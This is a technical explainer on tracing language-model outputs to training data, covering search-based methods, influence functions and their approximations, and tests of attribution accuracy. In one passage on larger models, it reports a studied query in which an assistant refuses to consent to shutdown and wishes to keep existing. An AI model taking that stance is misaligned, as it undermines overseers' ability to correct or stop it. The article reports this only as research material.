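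Each search method received the model's answer, sometimes with the question, and ranked the documents. For Qwen3-8B, one of the larger models, the table shows the percentage of answers for which a correct source ranked in the top ten. The rows from SBERT to Contriever show ready-made embedding networks.

| Method | Plain question | Words replaced | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash (word overlap) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
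| Fine-tuned embeddings | 17.4 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| SBERT-MiniLM, answer only | 28.4 | 40.6 | 9.3 |
| SBERT-MiniLM, question and answer | 39.7 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| SBERT-MPNet, answer only | 25.5 | 36.3 | 8.0 |
| SBERT-MPNet, question and answer | 38.1 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| BGE-base, answer only | 30.8 | 43.0 | 11.4 |
| BGE-base, question and answer | 43.1 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| Contriever, answer only | 32.4 | 42.8 | 10.6 |
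| Contriever, question and answer | 30.1 | 22.8 | 3.5 |
| SteerFuse | 76.4 | 30.1 | 20.1 |
| ScoringModel | 78.1 | 53.9 | 21.6 |

The researchers developed the last two methods themselves. SteerFuse combines embedding search with a comparison based on the activations each document produces in the model. ScoringModel is a network they trained on answers with known sources, using the decoys as examples of wrong sources. Averaged over all nine models and all forms of question, ScoringModel found a correct source 52.2% of the time and SteerFuse 42.3%, compared with 37.3% for the best ready-made method in each case. Every method did poorly on indirect questions, where even ScoringModel averaged only 17.7%.

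MinHash's near-zero score is little evidence about word search in general. MinHash measures the share of short word sequences that two texts have in common, which is bound to be tiny when a brief answer is compared with a full article. The study did not test BM25. ScoringModel's advantage may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere, since it learned from thousands of answers whose sources the researchers knew, and it searched a few thousand invented articles and their variants rather than billions of real documents.

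### When a search finds nothing

A search may fail because the model paraphrased its source or because the source is missing from the collection. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) took passages of books that commercial models had reproduced and looked for exact matches in more than 8 trillion tokens of public web text. About 61% of the passages were absent, as were 90% of those longer than 150 words. Yet 80 of the 81 books were available in Books3 or LibGen, two large collections of pirated books. The researchers regard this as strong circumstantial evidence that the models had trained on complete copies. Someone who had searched only the web text might have concluded that most of the passages were original.

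Searching the actual training data would avoid this problem, but few outsiders can do it. Ai2 publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. Most commercial developers do not publish theirs, and Willison points out that even most open-weight models come without the data an audit would need. OLMoTrace would work on any of these models, but only someone with the training data, usually the developer, could use it.

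## How do influence functions estimate a document's contribution, and what have they found?

A document can match a passage without having influenced the model. Influence functions estimate the effect of retraining without a document, using the gradients and curvature of a single trained model. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974 to study how far one observation can shift a statistical estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks. The method requires the training documents, as an exact search does, and also the model's weights.

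### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights that minimize the average loss over *n* examples. Now give one example, *z*, a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

The best weights shift slightly. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, but the new term adds a gradient of ε∇*L*(*z*). The weights must therefore move until the gradient of the original average has changed by the opposite amount. The Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, gives the size of that change: a small move Δθ changes the gradient by *H*Δθ. Setting *H*Δθ + ε∇*L*(*z*) to zero gives

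$$\Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

The query *z*′ is the output someone wants to trace, such as "Walt Disney" after the Disneyland prompt. Its loss changes by its own gradient multiplied by the move in the weights, which is −ε∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). Leaving out the factor −ε gives the influence of *z* on *z*′:

$$I(z,z')=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

With this sign convention, a positive influence means that giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss and makes the output more likely. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, so it should raise the query's loss by about *I*/*n*. If the behaviour of interest is the output's log-probability, *I*/*n* estimates the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so helpful examples have negative scores in their paper.

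The factor ∇*L*(*z*) measures how strongly the example would still change the weights at the end of training, and is close to zero for a passage the model already predicts almost perfectly. The factor ∇*L*(*z*′) shows which changes to the weights would affect the loss on the query. One can replace it with the gradient of any other quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the strength of an internal feature.

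The *H*⁻¹ term accounts for the rest of the training data. It shrinks an example's estimated effect in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small change to the model's parameters there would raise the loss on the other examples, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang demonstrated the difference this makes with a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without *H*⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a given test image of a 7. With it, many of those images turned out to make the model less likely to call the test image a 7, because they looked so different from it.

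### An example with three numbers

The numbers 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3. Fitting them by their mean is a very small case of training. The model has one weight, θ, and the loss for a number *x* is ½(*x* − θ)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 3. There, the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1. To predict the effect of dropping the 6, set ε to −1/3:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\left(-\tfrac13\right)\times 1\times(-3)=-1$$

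The formula predicts that the fit will move from 3 to 2, a change of −1. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

The error arises because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, and each number supplies a third of that curvature. Removing the 6 leaves two thirds, so the same pull moves the fit one and a half times as far. With *n* numbers, the true move is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the prediction, which is 50% larger for three numbers but only 0.03% larger for 3,000.

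The second half of the formula adds its own error. If the query is the number 5, its gradient at θ = 3 is −2, so the influence of the 6 is (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6. The sign is positive because the 6 pulls the fit towards 5. Dropping the 6 should raise the query's loss by 6/3 = 2, but the true rise is 4.125, because the loss is itself curved and the formula approximates it with a straight line.

Both errors almost vanish if the dataset contains 1,000 copies of each number. Dropping a single 6 then raises the query's loss by 0.002001, compared with a predicted 0.002. However, dropping all 1,000 copies of the 6 brings back the original mistake, because the predicted moves add up to −1 while the fit actually moves by −1.5. Large training sets therefore make the formula more accurate for one document, but not necessarily for a publisher's whole archive.

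### What changes in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, but neither is true of a large language model. The loss may be flat in some directions, so that *H* has no inverse, and curve downwards in others, so that the formula moves the weights in the wrong direction.

Researchers usually replace *H* with the Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The Gauss-Newton matrix treats the network's outputs as if they changed in proportion to its weights, and it never gives a negative curvature. Damping limits how much the inverse can amplify the gradient. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, its inverse multiplies the gradient by 1,000, but a damping of 0.1 reduces that factor to about 10. Deng and colleagues warn that the right amount of damping is hard to choose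 without a known answer to check against, and that too little can make the estimates much worse.

These changes also alter what the formula estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes the new quantity as the result of a modified training problem, in which one example counts more and the model is penalized for moving away from its current weights and outputs. The estimate therefore describes small adjustments to the finished model. It cannot show that a document caused a large reorganization of the network early in training, and how well it predicts actual retraining has to be tested by experiment.

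### Approximating the curvature

The largest model that Chang and colleagues traced has 8 billion weights. Its Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so a computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need roughly 16,000 years to invert the Hessian.

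Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix down. A program can multiply the Hessian for one training example by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Repeating this with many examples produces an estimate that gradually approaches *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*′). But Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of repetitions, and that the process must restart for each query. Before their study, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million weights.

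The cheapest alternative is to replace *H* with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring curvature. The influence is then just the product of the two gradients, a measure of how similar they are. In one layer, where each token contributes the outer product of an output gradient *g* and an input *x*, this product is

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s}\,(g_t\cdot g'_s)\,(x_t\cdot x'_s)$$

The sum runs over every pair of tokens, one from each text. Two texts score highly if they contain tokens for which the layer received similar inputs and needed similar corrections. The score can be computed without knowing the rest of the training data, but ignoring that data is also its weakness. In a model with 810 million weights, Grosse and colleagues found that the passages with the highest gradient products had no noticeable relationship to the query. When they included an estimate of the curvature, the top passages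 clearly shared words with the query.

They made that estimate with a refinement of K-FAC, short for Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, which James Martens and Roger Grosse had published in 2015 as a way to speed up training. K-FAC ignores curvature between weights in different layers, so each layer has a separate and much smaller matrix. Within a layer, the curvature between two weights is the average product of their gradients, *g*ᵢ*x*ⱼ and *g*ₖ*x*ₗ, computed on tokens that the software samples from the model's own predictions. K-FAC approximates this average by treating inputs and output gradients as independent:

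$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_i x_j\,g_k x_l\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[g_i g_k\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[x_j x_l\big]$$

The first average on the right comes from a matrix *S* that describes only the output gradients, and the second from a matrix *A* that describes only the inputs. To apply the inverse curvature to a gradient matrix *V*, the software computes *S*⁻¹*VA*⁻¹. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact curvature matrix would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while *A* and *S* together have about 34 million.

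The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and *x* and *g* are both 2 on half of all tokens and both 0 on the rest. The true average of *g*²*x*² is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of *g*², which is 2, by the average of *x*², also 2, to get 4.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, fixes this. It uses *A* and *S* only to choose a set of directions in the layer's weights. It then measures the average squared gradient along each direction, which gives 8 in the example. Storing the directions and measurements takes three numbers per weight in a square layer, and 5.25 per weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. The curvature data can therefore need several times as much memory as the model.

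The software has to fit these matrices only once per model. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that fitting them took 1.2 hours even for a tiny model with about 1.6 million weights under analysis. Arnoldi iteration, an earlier way of approximating the curvature, needed about 120 times as much computation for each pair of texts and gave poor estimates.

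### The cost of the training gradients

Even with an easily computed substitute for the Hessian, influence functions require a gradient for every training document. For a full pretraining collection, this takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this. One was to use a variant of BM25 to select the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, and compute gradients only for those. This is fast, but it discards passages that affect an output without resembling it, which are the ones that make influence functions worth computing.

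The other was to handle many queries at once. The software computes *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*′) for each query and compresses the results so that hundreds fit in memory. It then goes through the training passages once, comparing each passage's gradient with all the queries before discarding it, so a new query requires another pass.

Random projection makes gradients small enough to store by multiplying each one by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which produces a much shorter vector. If this vector is long enough, dot products between gradients stay roughly the same. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, flattens each gradient into one long vector before projecting it. Reducing the gradient of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers this way would take a random matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra, from Sang Keun Choe and colleagues, instead shortens *x* and *g* separately. It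 reduces each to 64 numbers using a matrix with about 262,000 entries, and the outer product of the two shortened vectors also has 4,096 numbers.

Projection also solves the Hessian problem. TRAK replaces the Hessian with a matrix of correlations between the shortened gradients, which for this layer is only 4,096 by 4,096 and easy to invert. Chang and colleagues stored 65,536 numbers for each of their 365 million passages, in an index that took up 87 terabytes. Storing the full gradients at four bytes per weight would have taken about 12 million terabytes. Once the index is built, each new query requires only computing the query's gradient and searching the index.

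Open-source libraries now handle most of this work. Bergson, which Lucia Quirke and colleagues released in 2026, can store full or projected gradients for later queries. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor in the paper's tests. The library saves time by choosing, for each layer, whether to multiply out the gradient or keep *g* and *x* separate. It ran K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights using four H200 processors.

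On a model with 3 billion weights, dattri-LLM used about 14% as much memory as Bergson for these two methods, partly because it compressed the gradients while Bergson worked with full-sized curvature matrices. The speed tests covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. They show that the methods can feasibly run on large models, but not that they can search trillions of tokens with little computation. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) still say that tracking gradients across billions of weights takes too many resources to be practical.

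### TrackStar's corrections

Shrinking the gradients does not ensure a good ranking. Chang and colleagues found that long, irrelevant passages often came first because they had large gradients. Their method, TrackStar, adds several corrections to the basic gradient product:

- Before projection, it divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimizer already recorded during training. This prevents a few unusually large entries from dominating.
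- After projection, it applies a correlation matrix like TRAK's. It mixes in correlations from the queries themselves, which reduces the effect of wording that every query shares, such as "is located in the following country".
- It scales every gradient to the same length, so a passage cannot rank highly just because its gradient is large.

The researchers tested the corrections separately by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of the same facts they later traced in the full training data. For each method, the table gives the mean reciprocal rank of sentences that state the fact, and the average rise in the right answer's probability after one more gradient step on each of the method's top ten sentences. Gecko is a text-embedding model.

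| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Gradient product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Gradient product, equal lengths | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Equal lengths and optimizer correction | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Equal lengths and correlation matrix (LoGra) | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| All three corrections | 0.295 | 0.87% |
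| TrackStar, with queries mixed into the matrix | 0.365 | 0.90% |

Equalizing the lengths made the largest difference. A small test can be misleading, as TRAK's results show. TRAK scored 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 wrong sentences per fact to choose from, as earlier studies had done, but its score collapsed in the larger test. They attribute the collapse to the lack of length scaling and to a correction that TRAK applies to whole passages rather than to single tokens.

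### What larger models draw on

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights, in the first study of influence in models of this size. For most of their experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data. They calculated influence using only the weights in the MLP layers, which make up most of a language model. Many of the queries were answers from a fine-tuned chatbot larger than any of the four models, so the results concern what pretraining contributes to such answers rather than why the chatbot produced them.

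The kind of passage that ranked highly changed with the size of the model. In one query, an assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown and says it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with this answer but had little or no connection to its subject. One discussed Anglican churches in colonial America that had "grown accustomed to existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, wants its crew to stay.

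A word problem about a girl selling hair clips gave a similar result. A top passage for the smallest model came from a legal dispute over clips securing an elevator, while one for the largest contained a calculation about the average number of friends in a group. The researchers also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish. The English passages that had influenced the original query had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but the English passages' influence grew with model size.

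These examples are somewhat selective. Some come from slightly below the top of the ranking, and the researchers generally set aside passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They do not know whether those influences were errors or real effects. Still, selection alone does not easily explain the trend across four models, since the same filter applied to all of them.

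Influence was uneven but not concentrated in a few passages. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7. For eight queries on the largest model, no passage had an influence above 1, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an increase of about 10%. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the study, concludes that the model does not appear to be reciting individual training examples.

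To check that the method could detect recitation, Grosse and colleagues traced six famous quotations. The top passages always contained the exact words, but their influence scores varied widely. The top passage scored 0.452 for a section of the Gettysburg Address and only 0.009 for the first line of *Anna Karenina*. The second score is probably so low because the model already predicts such a famous line with near certainty, so one more copy can add little. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a passage as the source.

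Word order also mattered. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", influential passages mentioned the office before the name. When the researchers wrote test passages with the name first, the influence fell almost to zero. An article that opens with George Washington and then calls him the first president may contribute very little to the model's ability to name him, even though it would be an excellent match in a text search.

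### Searching a full training set

Chang and colleagues pretrained their 8-billion-weight model themselves, so they could search all of its training data. They trained it on two passes through C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens, and used TrackStar to rank every passage for each fact. Earlier studies of models with billions of weights had traced fewer than 100 outputs through samples of the training data.

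BM25, which matches words, placed a passage that states the fact in the top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. Word matching suits questions about facts because a passage that answers one usually contains both names in the fact. TrackStar was better at finding text that raised the probability of the right answer. In the Wikipedia test, the sentences it chose raised that probability more than the sentences already known to state the fact, which raised it by only 0.52%.

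In the search of C4, the method closest to a plain product of the two gradients had the smallest effect of all, at 0.04%. This measure might be expected to favour gradient methods, because the immediate effect of a small gradient step depends on that product. Chang and colleagues think TrackStar's corrections remove noise from the ranking.

Many of the high-ranking passages that didn't state the fact still supported a good guess. The model completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes on Ethiopian affairs. For a query about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Across all queries, 62% of the top-ten passages contained at least part of the answer.

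Other results suggest flaws in the method. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one highly ranked passage was a website notice repeating that an entry was "only available in English". TrackStar adds up gradients over a whole passage, so a passage with many weakly relevant phrases can outrank one that states the fact clearly once. Passages that state the fact also appeared in the top ten less often for the most frequent facts than for moderately frequent ones. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned the most frequent facts early, which left the passages stating them with very small gradients.

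### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers they have seen. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, trained on the same data. Ranking all of that data for one query would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, from across the training run. They used EK-FAC to score every sampled document against 80 questions per model. Computing the document gradients took longer than estimating the curvature, even though the curvature estimates for the two models involved more than 300 billion numbers.

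Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others required simple math: two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, solving linear equations for the larger, and finding the slope of a line for both. The researchers traced the whole worked solution, not just the final number.

The answer to a factual question often appeared in the 500 most influential documents. This happened for 55% of questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when the sample contained it, and neither did the answers to the intermediate steps. Many of the same documents influenced different mathematical problems of the same type. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another with different numbers. There was no such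 pattern for factual questions.

For most of the slope problems, the top 100 documents included several that explained how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or in code. Code was much more common among the most influential documents for mathematical questions than in the training data as a whole, both in documents that made the solutions more likely and in those that made them less likely. Individual documents also had less influence, per unit of information in the output, on mathematical solutions than on factual answers. A model that learns a method from many worked examples would depend less on any one of them.

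The fall from 55% to 30% between the two models seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that influential passages state the fact more often as models grow. But the comparison is weak, because only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both Command R models and the sample covered a small part of the training data. Ruis and colleagues note that sampling matters more for facts than for mathematics, because a fact may depend on a few documents that the sample misses, while a sample of this size is likely to include many explanations of how to calculate a slope.

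## How far can influence scores be trusted, and do other methods do better?

The influence formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there, and that removing a document changes the weights only slightly. Large language models do not reliably meet any of these conditions. Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix make the formula usable, but only by changing what it estimates.

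### What the scores estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how far this new quantity lies from the leave-one-out effect. They traced the difference to five causes:

- Retraining starts from the original weights, while the formula describes small moves away from the finished ones.
- Damping holds the weights close to their current values.
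- If training stopped early, training again without the document also improves the model on everything else. The formula leaves this out.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software only approximates the inverse of the curvature.

The starting point for retraining can affect the result even when the usual assumptions hold for the full dataset. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Document P pulls *a* + *b* towards 2, and document Q pulls *a* towards 2. Training on both documents gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. If training then continues without Q, the weights don't change, because *a* + *b* is already 2. But if training restarts from zero with P alone, both weights rise equally and end at 1. Q's leave-one-out effect on *a* is therefore 1. Its influence score is 0, because the finished model fits Q perfectly and Q's gradient is zero.

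Bae and colleagues found that the first three causes account for most of the difference. They then wrote down the problem that the damped formula does solve, which is to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

Here θ*ₛ* is the finished weights, *Dᵢ* measures how far the prediction on example *i* has moved from the finished model's prediction, and λ is the damping. The solution is a model that is worse at predicting document *z* but otherwise changes as little as possible. Grosse and colleagues adopted this modified problem for their language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this problem, not an approximation to the original one.

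To test the idea, Bae and colleagues deleted one random training example at a time, 20 times for each of several image classifiers. The table shows how well the influence scores correlated with the actual changes in loss on handwritten digits, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Training continued from the finished weights | Modified problem |
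|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The scores predicted the solution to the modified problem well but barely predicted the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that this is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They also see the third cause as an advantage of the formula, since the benefit of extra training is unrelated to the deleted example. But finding out whether a model would have written a sentence without a certain document requires the leave-one-out effect, and a document that shaped the model early can score close to zero, as Q does. The gap between the scores and the results of retraining also grows when researchers remove more examples at once.

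### Noise in the true effect

Some of the poor correlations in the table may come from the randomness of retraining rather than from the formula, because removing one example out of thousands barely changes the average result across runs. Suppose the log-probability of an output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a document lowers it by 0.001 on average. It would take 20,000 independent runs with the document and 20,000 without it just to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect.

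Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy". A method may accurately estimate the average effect of removing an example and still correlate poorly with any single retraining. In their small experiments, common attribution methods approximated the range of retrained models well.

Averaging over training runs can also hide a training point's effect. In a simple curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A ranking by average effect would place this point too low.

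### Three kinds of test

Because single deletions are so noisy, researchers usually test attribution methods on larger changes. The linear datamodeling score uses random subsets of the training data. Researchers retrain a model on each subset *Sⱼ* and record its output. They also add up the attribution scores τ*ᵢ* of the documents in that subset, and then compare the two lists:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(A(S_j))\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_j\Big)$$

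The symbol ρ is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both lists rank the subsets in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The test closely follows the definition of causal influence, but it requires retraining the model many times, so it suits small models.

A more targeted test is to delete the documents a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour weakens more than it does after other deletions. Yu and colleagues did this on a benchmark of factual questions. At the largest number of deletions they tried, accuracy fell by 30% when they removed the documents ranked highest by EK-FAC, compared with 8% for TRAK and 7% for a plain gradient product.

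The easiest test is to check whether a method can find sources that the researchers already know. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on invented facts, such as the fixed value that a made-up function returns. For a fact taught by *N* documents, they counted how many of those documents appeared in a method's top *N* results. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question reduced TRAK's figure almost to zero. BM25, the word-matching score, did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

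Yu and colleagues identified two reasons for the failures. If the model gives a token probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact contribute almost nothing. Averaging over a whole document also dilutes the scores of the few relevant tokens. They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), whose gradient lacks this factor, and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one of the hardest settings, the plain gradient product had found 1% of the sources. Changing the loss alone raised this to 35%, selecting tokens alone to 30%, and doing both to 100%.

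These tests measure different things. A method that estimated the leave-one-out effect perfectly would give low scores to 50 documents that all teach the same fact, so a method can retrieve poorly and still estimate that effect well. But the new loss also helped in the removal test, which removes whole groups of documents. The decrease in accuracy grew to 40% for TRAK and, with token selection added, to 46% for EK-FAC. Dropping the factor therefore seems to recover causally relevant evidence, at least for groups.

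In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) corrected influence scores differently, by subtracting the scores that the model already gave before fine-tuning and averaging the scores from several stages of fine-tuning. In a test that traced false statements to the fine-tuning examples behind them, a true source outranked a randomly chosen other example 91.64% of the time on average. At the same rate, a true source in a collection with a million other documents would rank behind more than 80,000 of them on average.

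### Training with and without a property

Fine-tuning on invented facts is very different from pretraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on pretraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained the property. If only the first model learned the property, they checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

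The models had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers studied four grammatical patterns:

- "There" with quantifiers: English allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- The order of words in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
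- Words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

For the largest training set, removing the sentences with "anymore" and similar words cut the model's accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Facts were harder to isolate. The researchers removed every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and also sentences that named only one part if it was fairly rare. Yet accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved because a competing answer had disappeared. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model could pick "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Only 261 facts in the Wikipedia experiment, and 52 in the other, met the condition that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model did not.

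Sindlinger and colleagues then ranked about 5 million sentences for each query. They subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one, which should cancel whatever the two versions share. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and a plain gradient product.

When the best influence method for each pattern was used, 86% of the top ten sentences contained the "there" pattern, at most 51% contained question order or "anymore", and 30% contained reflexive pronouns. For facts, the share was at most 35% in a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% in Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while the gradient product was always the weakest. BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly, since "himself" is easy to match, and equalled the best influence method on question order, but it did worse on the other patterns and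 on facts.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Sentences naming one entity could still matter, because training on many mentions of "Paris" may make a model more likely to give it as an answer. Other sentences stated the same relation about other entities, or contained words such as "capital of" without either entity.

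Some misses look more like flaws in the method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text.

The scores for facts are low partly because the counting was strict. A sentence that named one entity counted as a miss even if it belonged to the material whose removal had made the model forget the fact. There is also some evidence that indirect sentences contribute. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by William Dai and others (2026), who removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the grammatical pattern under study. This lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

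The precision figures come from one random seed per model and from models far smaller than those in commercial use. They also depend on knowing a wrong version of each sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts and two of the patterns, but not for reflexive pronouns or "anymore". Sindlinger and colleagues warn that using such scores could lead to paying people unfairly and blaming the wrong documents.

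### Retraining many times

Several other methods try to avoid the formula's assumptions. One is datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record an output from each, and fit a linear equation with one coefficient per document. Each coefficient estimates how much including that document adds to the output on average.

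Datamodels can give credit to a document whose leave-one-out effect is zero. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and a model can reproduce the fact if it was trained on either. Removing one from the full dataset changes nothing. But if each document is in a random half of the training subsets, a model trained on the first document can always reproduce the fact, and a model trained without it can do so half the time. Each document therefore gets a coefficient of 0.5. With ten such documents, the coefficient falls to about 0.002, because at least one of the others is nearly always present.

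With enough runs, retraining is the most direct of the alternatives because it measures retrained models instead of predicting their behavior. But it takes too much compute to use on large models, and even a thousand runs would give far too few outputs to fit a separate coefficient for each of billions of documents.

### Following the training run

Another approach uses the course of training as well as its end point. TracIn, from Garima Pruthi and colleagues (2020), takes the model's weights at several saved stages θ*ₖ* and adds up the gradient products, multiplied by the step size:

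$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla L(z',\theta_k)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

This method estimates how much each training step on a document helped the model on the query at the time of that step. It doesn't require curvature, but it does require the document's gradient at every saved checkpoint, and it doesn't account for how later training changes the effect.

Unrolling methods include those later changes. Let *r* be the change in the weights that would follow from removing document *z*. At each step the software updates it by

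$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where *Hₜ* is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and the last term appears only when that batch contains *z*. In the earlier example of a single weight, document P moves it halfway to 1 and document Q then moves it halfway to 3. With a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.5, *r* is −0.5 after P. At the next step the factor 1 − 0.5 reduces it to −0.25, so the recursion correctly predicts that removing P lowers the final weight by 0.25.

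In realistic models, the recursion is only approximate and takes a lot of compute. SOURCE, from Juhan Bae and colleagues (2024), reduces the compute by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as roughly constant within each. In the test with invented functions by Yu and colleagues, the standard forms of TracIn and SOURCE each found at most 35% of the sources, so information about the training run did not by itself solve the retrieval problem.

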